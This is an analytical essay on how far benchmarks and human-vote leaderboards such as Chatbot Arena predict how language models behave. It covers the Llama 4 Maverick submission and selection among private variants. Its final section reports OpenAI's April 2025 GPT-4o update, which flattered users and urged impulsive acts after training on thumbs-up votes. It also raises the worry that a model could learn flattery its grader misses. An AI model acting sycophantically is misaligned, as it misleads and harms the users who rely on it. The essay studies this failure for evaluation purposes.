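Schaeffer and colleagues found far more agreement than seven matches in 160. Chance would be a poor explanation if the 160 scores were independent, but 57 of them are for individual MMLU subjects, and four come from scoring the same GSM8K maths questions in different ways. Even benchmarks with different questions can be near duplicates. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between OlympiadBench and OmniMath, two collections of hard maths problems.

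The agreement is probably due mainly to model size, since larger models in a family usually do better on exams and also write answers that people prefer. The Llama 2 result therefore doesn't show that a benchmark can tell apart two models of the same size. A developer comparing two training recipes needs a benchmark that can do this, but the models in this study differed in size and were trained with much the same recipe.

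Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the human ratings from about 150 benchmark scores. They fitted a linear formula to three of the models and applied it to the fourth. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings. With so many inputs and only three models, infinitely many formulas fit perfectly, so only the prediction for the fourth model tests the method. That test is easy when the fourth model is the 34-billion-parameter one, because a guess between the ratings of the 13- and 70-billion models would also be close. A fair comparison would be a prediction from the number of parameters alone. The researchers warn against overinterpreting their result.

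They also found only three independent patterns in the table of correlations, which they interpreted as general ability plus subtler factors such as safety. With four models there can't be more than three, because once the average is subtracted from each test's scores, any three of the four results determine the last. Random scores would also give three patterns.

The exceptions for safety come from the same four models, so they call for the same caution. If the models were ranked at random in 55 independent categories, about two categories would show the exact reverse of the benchmark order. The ratings also measure preference over GPT-3.5 rather than the number of harmful answers. In *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, Meta counted harmful answers and found a low percentage of safety violations at every size. Schaeffer and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence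 that larger Llama 2 models were less safe, but they do show that good general scores are no reason to assume good ratings on safety prompts.

A study of a broader sample of models gives some support to the case for benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as well as rankings on tests of the same ability. This pattern would be expected if a general ability lay behind most of the scores, and it makes it more plausible that a strong model will also do well on requests that no benchmark covers. It also means that a high score on a reasoning test may reveal little about reasoning in particular. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often agreed only weakly. The study did not compare benchmarks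 with human ratings, so it does not show whether users would rank the 53 models in the same way.

### Reweighting benchmarks to match preferences

A benchmark normally counts every question equally, though some questions may be better indicators of what users want. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested whether giving the questions different weights would make a benchmark's ranking of models match a set of preferences.

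They used the public results of 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. Each model i has a mark x_im on each question m, and its new score is a weighted sum of those marks:

s_i = w_1 x_i1 + w_2 x_i2 + … + w_M x_iM

The weights are chosen to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss over pairs of models in which i ranks above j in the target preferences. This is the same loss that developers use for reward models, with s_i and s_j in place of the scores of two answers. A question gets a large weight if the preferred models tend to answer it correctly and the others tend to get it wrong.

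They then learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones not used in the training. The table shows how often each method correctly ordered pairs of models with at least 70 billion parameters, where guessing would score 50%.

| Target preference (and the reward model that supplied it) | All questions equal | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 54% | 68% | 78% |
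| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 48% | 62% | 62% |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Honesty (DPA) | 57% | 68% | 75% |

The first column is directly relevant to the Llama 2 result. Its models come from many developers and are all large, so size does less to distinguish them, and the ordinary benchmark average predicted preferences little better than chance. Reweighting recovered much of the missing information in three of the four cases. In the case where it did no better than the best single task, the plain average had no useful correlation with the preferences. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that reweighting works only for benchmarks that already have some positive relation to the preferences.

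However, the researchers simulated the preferences by having reward models, rather than people, score each model's answers to IFEval, a benchmark of precise instructions such as word limits. These prompts are an odd basis for judging honesty. The experiment shows that weights learned from small models can predict how a given reward model will rank large ones, but not whether users would agree with the ranking. Reward models also have weaknesses, such as giving higher scores to certain layouts.

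The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to give good results when the researchers didn't know which models were most informative. About 20 models were enough when chosen with hindsight, but the researchers found no way to identify those 20 in advance. A company with 20 models and a few thousand user votes can't yet rely on this method. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who already has a reliable ranking to train on may not need a new benchmark.

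### Stress tests after reinforcement learning

A benchmark can also fail because its questions are too similar to the ones developers train on. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, where the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The results apply directly to the reinforcement learning on checkable answers that most developers now add, but only by analogy to RLHF, which uses human preferences.

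Most benchmarks of this kind come in two parts, a training set and a test set, on the assumption that success on unseen test questions shows that the model has learned something general. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the training set and another on the test set itself, and ran both on the test set. They call the difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

gap = (accuracy of test-trained copy − accuracy of training-set copy) / accuracy of test-trained copy

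A model trained on the test questions should clearly outperform a copy trained on the training set if those questions require something the training set didn't teach. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, there was almost no difference. Accuracy on GSM8K was 91.7% after training on the training set and 91.9% after training on the test set, a gap of 0.16%, and both copies scored 74.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the same model to imitate worked solutions, the gap on MATH was 35%.

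They infer that the test sets are too similar to the training sets to measure generalisation. Another possible explanation is that models trained by reinforcement learning had little chance to memorise the answers. A model trained by imitation is given the right solution and can copy it, whereas a model trained on rewards gets only a signal of whether its own attempts were right. On MATH, training on a tenth of the training set gave almost the whole improvement (from 68.8% to 73.6%), which suggests that the training mostly brought out skills the model already had. On this reading, a gap near zero is not by itself a fault in the benchmark. The case against the benchmarks depends more on the results when the questions were changed.

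In one stress test, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of increasingly different ones. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.25 percentage points higher than its untrained version on the most similar problems and 2.5 points lower on the most different. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.25 points higher on the most similar and 3.75 points lower on the most different. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems and could be noise. The steady decline across the five groups in both models is better evidence that the gains from training shrink as the test problems become less like the training problems.

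Chen and colleagues also gave models maths problems to solve under an invented rule, for example that addition comes before multiplication. The 7-billion model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%, and in one example it ignored the new rule and applied the usual order. Human auditors found about 94% of a sample of the problems unambiguous and solvable. The researchers ran this comparison on the trained models, so it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the weakness. Users seldom redefine arithmetic, but many have house rules, such as a firm's own way of rounding. A good MATH score was a poor guide to how these models would handle such a rule.

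The researchers also trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH. The models' average scores across all levels were nearly the same, but on the harder levels, the model trained at that level scored well above the others. Averaging easy and hard questions together can hide such differences, and Chen and colleagues recommend reporting each difficulty level separately.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

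The weaknesses that Chen and colleagues found may be specific to a few maths tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the University of Oxford, looked at how researchers design benchmarks in general. Of 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models. The model GPT-4o mini screened these, and 29 expert reviewers checked the papers that passed. The review included the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark of what language models can do and reported results on it.

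The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the ability it set out to measure, which tasks it used to test that ability, how it scored the answers, and what it claimed based on the results.

| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Scores answers at least partly by human rating | 13.0% |
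| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned disputed ideas such as "harmlessness", so two benchmarks named for the same idea may measure different things. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a question has several good answers, scoring by exact match against one reference answer makes rankings vary from run to run. A leaderboard that averages these scores with maths or code results can hide this variation.

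The low share of papers with statistical tests matters most for close comparisons, where a small lead may be only noise.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how the choice of questions can mislead. AIME, an American maths competition that many developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Language models have trouble with large numbers, and a good AIME score doesn't predict how a model will cope with them in work such as accounting, where nobody has chosen the numbers to be easy.

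They recommend that benchmark makers define what the benchmark measures, exclude unrelated skills, sample questions representatively, disclose reused material, check for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. When they applied this list to GSM8K, they found the benchmark generally valid for school maths, though contamination had probably raised scores over time. They were more doubtful that its scores measure reasoning in general.

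The review is limited evidence that benchmark scores are wrong, because it assesses what papers report. A benchmark can predict behaviour well even if its paper never argued for its validity, and the evidence in the 53.4% of papers that presented some may be weak. Agreement between two reviewers assessing the same paper was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Bean and colleagues also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which feature heavily in product announcements.

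### Ranking models and relying on one

People disagree about benchmarks partly because they confuse the claim that benchmarks rank models correctly with the claim that a high score shows that a model is safe to rely on. The Llama 2 study supports the first claim for models of very different sizes, but even a perfect ranking would not be evidence for the second.

Rank correlation does not depend on the level of either measure. Suppose that four models give dangerous advice in 40, 30, 20 and 10% of medical conversations, and that a benchmark ranks them in that order. The rank correlation is perfect, but the best model still gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of ten. The correlation would be the same if the rates were 4, 3, 2 and 1%. The ranking is useful to a buyer who must choose one of the four, but a hospital deciding whether to use any of them needs the failure rate.

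The two claims also need different evidence. A ranking has to be tested on many models, preferably of similar size and from different developers, while reliability has to be tested with many trials of one model in the conditions of its use. If a model makes no serious mistake in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n. A model that makes no serious mistake on 500 questions could therefore still make one in about every 170, and lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a serious mistake. These limits apply to actual use only if the trials resemble the requests that users will make.

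Good results on hard tasks can't replace these trials, because the tasks that are hard for a model are not always hard for a person. According to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a summit in India in February 2026 that current systems can win maths olympiad gold but still make mistakes in primary-school maths. The newspaper also reported a firm's test that month, in which only 31 of 131 models answered "drive" when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get the car washed.

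Meta's safety evaluation for *Llama 2* was closer to a test of reliability than the 160 benchmarks were. Raters read the models' responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, including 623 with several turns, and scored each response on a five-point scale for safety violations. These scores give a violation rate for each model, not only a ranking. Meta cautioned that the results depended on its choice of prompts, its guidelines and the individual raters.

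## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 submission

Meta paid annotators to rate its Llama 2 models, but most of the human ratings that the public sees come from Chatbot Arena (renamed Arena in January 2026), where anyone can vote. In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from a different version than the one people could download. The dispute that followed, and a critical audit of the site published the same month, concerned how far developers can influence a ranking based on human votes.

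### How Arena works

Arena chooses the two models that answer a visitor's prompt. After reading the answers, the visitor can continue the conversation or vote. A visitor who votes can pick the better answer, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. Only then does the site reveal the models' names. Visitors can also compare models they pick themselves, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings.

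The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its founders presented it as a way to address the weaknesses of fixed benchmarks. Voters need no answer key, and because new questions arrive every day, a developer can't get a high score just by training on a leaked test. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert raters' votes. Other researchers came to use the votes as a standard, for instance when testing reward models.

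Arena's questions still don't represent every use of a chatbot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the audit published that April, points out that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters and that many of its visitors are developers. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. A company that wants a model to work through long contracts learns little from these votes.

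### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced the main statements from Meta and Arena on his blog. In his copy of the launch announcement, Meta praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited "an experimental chat version" with an Arena score of 1417. The Maverick weights that Meta publicly released were not those of the experimental version. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, AI researchers found that Meta acknowledged this in the fine print of its documentation, which described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality".

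Arena responded two days after the release by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. It said it would add the downloadable version to the site. It also said Meta should have made it clearer that the submission was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Arena was updating its policies to prevent such confusion.

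The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in the published battles, the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

AI News reported that the downloadable version ranked below several older models on Arena, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experimental version did much better, with a rating close to those of xAI's Grok 3 preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the sample output that LMArena published with its ranking code. The experimental version is rated about 8 points below a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means it would win about 49% of votes against that model.

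Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. A Meta executive also denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, according to Neowin. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that Arena did not forbid customised versions and that the submission had "Experimental" in its name. But readers could not tell from the name that the score did not apply to the free model.

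Visitors probably did prefer the experimental version's answers, but readers wrongly applied its score to another model. A developer who downloaded Maverick because of the 1417 score got a model that the voters had not rated. The episode suggests that tuning for conversation can move a model a long way up the ranking, though Meta did not say how else the two versions differed, so style may not explain the whole gap.

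### Choosing the best of many private variants

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested many more versions than the one it announced. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. To identify the developers, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found 16 more from Meta on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker, and Meta's count is probably high relative to other companies' because the period coincided with the Llama 4 launch.

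Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating is the variant's true strength plus noise from the limited number of votes. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of ten ratings will on average be 1.54σ above the true strength.

The size of σ depends on the number of votes. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a model's win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so σ is about 11 and the expected gain with ten variants is about 17. The table gives the gain for other cases, ignoring ties and any uncertainty in the opponents' ratings.

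| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 | 14 |

A 17-point lead corresponds to winning only 52.4% of votes, so users would hardly notice it. But it can move a model up several places when models are closely ranked.

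Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains. They simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and found that testing ten of them raised the best score by about 100 points, although elsewhere in the paper they put the gain at about 50 points for twenty variants. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrarily chosen variance and was unrelated to data from the site. In its own analysis, Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

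Much of the disagreement comes from treating different things as a gain. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the noise in 1,000 votes. Variants that differ this much must differ in true strength, and choosing the best of them partly means choosing a better model. If true strengths vary with standard deviation τ, the highest of ten ratings will on average exceed the family's average by

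1.54 √(τ² + σ²)

The fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this total is real, and the rest is luck. With τ = 20 and σ = 11, the total is about 35 points, 27 of them real and 8 luck.

Arena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is right if voters prefer the model that is best for users. But choosing among variants by their Arena scores is a form of best-of-n sampling, with whole models in place of answers and voters in place of the reward model. If voters favour something that doesn't help users, such as decoration, a developer that tests more variants will find one with more of it. Even the real part of the gain in score is then an improvement only by the voters' standard.

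Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves, submitting the same model, Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. Arena was right about the noise, since with intervals of about ±21 points, two ratings of one model differ by 12 points on average. But the noise also supports the researchers' point, because a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained from it.

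They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had looked like good candidates for release in Cohere's internal tests. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred one version. Private testing can in this way help a developer choose between models that its own tests can't separate.

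Choosing the variant with the highest rating favors lucky ones, but the resulting bias shrinks as new votes come in. If the best of ten variants is rated 17 points too high after 1,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more, its rating over all 3,000 votes will be only about 6 points too high. A rating based on the new votes alone would not have this bias. Arena made this argument and promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

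Singh and colleagues also objected that the practice was an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Several of the paper's researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They say that Cohere's private submissions began with their experiments. Arena also promised that a future policy would state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

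No one has published the scores of Meta's other variants, so it is impossible to tell how much of Maverick's score of 1417 came from picking a variant that scored well by luck, how much from picking the one voters liked best, and how much from tuning that all the variants shared.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers who serve their own models to Arena also see the prompts that visitors type. These prompts are useful for training, and Singh and colleagues found that a few companies received most of them. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of the site's data, OpenAI 20.4%, 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models a combined 8.9%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, while the maximum for models from the small company Reka was 3.3%.

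Arena objected to the paper's claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the site, and put the figure at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one counts only fully open-source models, not open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama. Adding the paper's figures for the two groups gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena did not dispute that it shows some models more often, but said it favours the best models, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

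Developers can also use recent prompts to prepare for future ones. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. New questions therefore only partly protect against training to the test.

To estimate the benefit of training on Arena data, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same settings, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each version on the exam benchmark MMLU.

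| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's widely quoted gain of 112% refers to the win rate, which more than doubled. Singh and colleagues take the slight fall in MMLU score as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena.

Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed test without human votes and so can't show what would happen on the live site. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation was measured across models in general and may not hold for models trained on Arena's own prompts. MMLU is a weak test of whether the gains are narrow, because a model can get better at conversation without getting better at exam questions. A set of open-ended prompts from another source would have tested this more directly.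 The experiment still shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on questions of the same kind.

Retired models are another problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating earned on an older mix of questions, and that mix has changed. The share of prompts in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Closed models were somewhat less likely to disappear than open ones, at 80% compared with 88 to 89%.

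### Style control

If long and heavily formatted answers win votes, Arena can estimate how much they help and subtract it. It calls this adjustment style control. Arena uses an extended Bradley–Terry formula in which a vote depends on the style of the two answers as well as the strength of the two models:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is a difference in style between the two answers, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give it. The weights and the ratings are fitted together. The weights can be estimated because a model's answers vary in style, so it gives the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others.

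Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are usually longer. If the fitted weight makes the usual length difference worth 50 points, A's lead with style control is 20 points. The formula then predicts that A would win about 53% of votes if both answers were equally long.

Style control adjusts only for features that have a term in the formula. The effects of flattery, warmth or a confident tone that makes a wrong answer sound right would remain unless Arena found a way to measure them. The adjustment can also remove too much, because some long answers win by containing more useful information, and the formula treats that length the same as padding. The adjusted ranking is therefore better understood as a second measurement than as the true ranking. A model that drops sharply after the adjustment probably got much of its rating from style.

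### Arena in 2026

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which Arena last updated on 30 April 2026, sets out the current leaderboard rules. The leaderboard lists only models available to the public. A developer may launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version. A score for a chat version of Maverick that Meta never released could not stay on the leaderboard under these rules.

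The rules still let developers test several variants anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw any variants they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, for example three at a time, but the policy does neither. It does mark a previously tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. Developers still receive conversation data from tests of their unreleased models.

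Other changes partly address the critics' objections. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, and once it starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test. Each battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Arena says it reweights the votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the ratings. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't show how a retired model would have done on questions that visitors began asking after it was removed.

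The site has grown quickly, and in January 2026 it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By the first week of July, its text leaderboard covered 369 models and 7.15 million votes, according to TechCentral (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 1509, but the top ten models were within about 30 points of one another. Even a 30-point lead means winning only 54% of votes, so the order among the leaders is a poor guide to which model a given user would prefer.

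Arena now also sells services to the developers it ranks. In its funding announcement, LMArena (2026) said that it earns revenue from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, which cited TechCrunch. Its annualised revenue had risen from $30 million to $100 million in the first half of the year.

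When LMArena became a company in 2025, it promised to stay neutral and argued that its business depended on the community's trust. None of the audits shows that customers receive better ratings. Outsiders can check part of the process, because Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. But Singh and colleagues found that the published datasets left out battles with private models, which an auditor would need to measure selection.

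Arena has also begun to rank models on alignment, a category closer to reliability. According to UA.News, it covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have completed a task. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking.

### Later audits of the votes

Small leads at the top of the ranking are easily overturned. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.00348% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset, about one in 29,000, changed which model came first. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the votes that would change the result. When they removed 1% of votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77% of trials. The changes in the other 23% are what one would expect if the leading models were almost tied.

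*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that bad actors could also substantially shift rankings of this kind.

Voters' standards have also risen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

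The same voters became harsher over time, so new voters alone don't explain the rise. However, the researchers identified voters by IP address, which several people may share. The rise also remained after they accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. They had only labels for these, not the prompts themselves, so they can't rule out subtler changes in what people asked.

The rankings were much steadier. In 2024, when most votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend. This is good evidence for comparing models by votes, at least when the models meet in the same period. But a higher Arena rating did not mean that visitors were satisfied more often. The researchers estimated that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period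 (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

A developer who tracks how often users call answers bad could mistake this change in standards for a decline in the model. The researchers suggest keeping some unchanged models in the test as a reference. They also estimated the monthly change from other models' battles, and subtracting it reduced the average rise in a model's share of "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

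## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies also collect votes inside their own products. ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that it had trained partly on these votes. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI had seen little sign of this behaviour in its checks before the release, and it began to withdraw the update four days after starting to release it.

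Most of what outsiders know about the release comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). It contains no test scores, reward weights or sample sizes, and OpenAI calls its explanation of what caused the sycophancy an early assessment.

### A reward based on users' votes

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. For each update, it tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The finished model's behaviour depends on the weight given to each signal.

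The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

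An example with invented numbers shows how changes that each look harmless can fail together. A user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer sets out the risks, and a flattering one praises the user's courage. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A second signal, for user approval, scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has weight w, each answer's total reward is:

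total = w × primary score + (1 − w) × approval score

The frank answer leads by 0.7w − 0.4, so it wins when w is above about 0.57. Suppose w starts at 0.7 and two separate changes to the training each lower it by 0.1.

| Version | w | Frank answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Frank answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 99% |
| With either change alone | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 73% |
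| With both changes | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 8% |

The last column assumes that the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, and that the developer trained it fully with a KL penalty of strength 0.02. Training then multiplies the odds of the frank answer by e^(lead/0.02), so small differences in reward become large differences in behaviour.

A developer who checked only which answer the model usually gives would approve each change separately, and the combined model would then flatter almost everyone. Measuring how often the model flatters would warn the developer before the changes were combined, because one change alone raises the rate from 1% to 27%. OpenAI's release checks did not include this measurement.

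### What the checks measured

In its offline evaluations, OpenAI runs a new model on fixed sets of prompts and treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. The prompts covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The scores generally looked good, including those for behaviour, but none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. A model can solve equations correctly and still praise a bad investment.

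OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Neither kind of test covers conversations in which someone with no bad intent describes a quarrel or a plan, where a sycophantic model can do harm by taking their side. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

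In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and how much people used the model. Users seemed to like the update. But if flattery earns thumbs-up ratings, a model trained to earn them will do well on a test that counts them. Anthropic's check with split reward models had the same weakness.

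Expert testers also talked to the model before release, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged, although the company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The vibe check was the only check that produced a warning, and it gave no score or clear description of the fault.

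### Launch and rollback

Some testers felt uneasy about the update, but it had good evaluation results and users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI decided to launch it, citing the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

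In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's longer explanation, Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That is fair in hindsight, but it doesn't show that testers' unease is usually a better guide than the metrics. To judge that, we would need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI doesn't give that figure.

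OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations.

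### A missing test or a limit of testing

One can read the episode as a simple omission. OpenAI's release process lacked a test for sycophancy, and the company could add one. OpenAI already knew about the problem, its Model Spec discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance.

Results from the next major release, GPT-5, support this reading. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model in August, reports that OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real traffic and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast version than with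 GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paid users.

Sycophancy fell by 64% on the fixed test, close to the fall in real use, which is evidence that the test predicted behaviour in use. This also suggests that an A/B test can detect sycophancy if the developer counts sycophantic responses instead of measuring users' approval. But OpenAI does not describe the grader or say whether the same one supplied the training reward and both measurements. If the same grader was used throughout, the model could have learned forms of flattery that it misses, and neither measurement would show them. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises this worry. It calls subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term, but argues that targeting one bad behaviour won't work in the long term.

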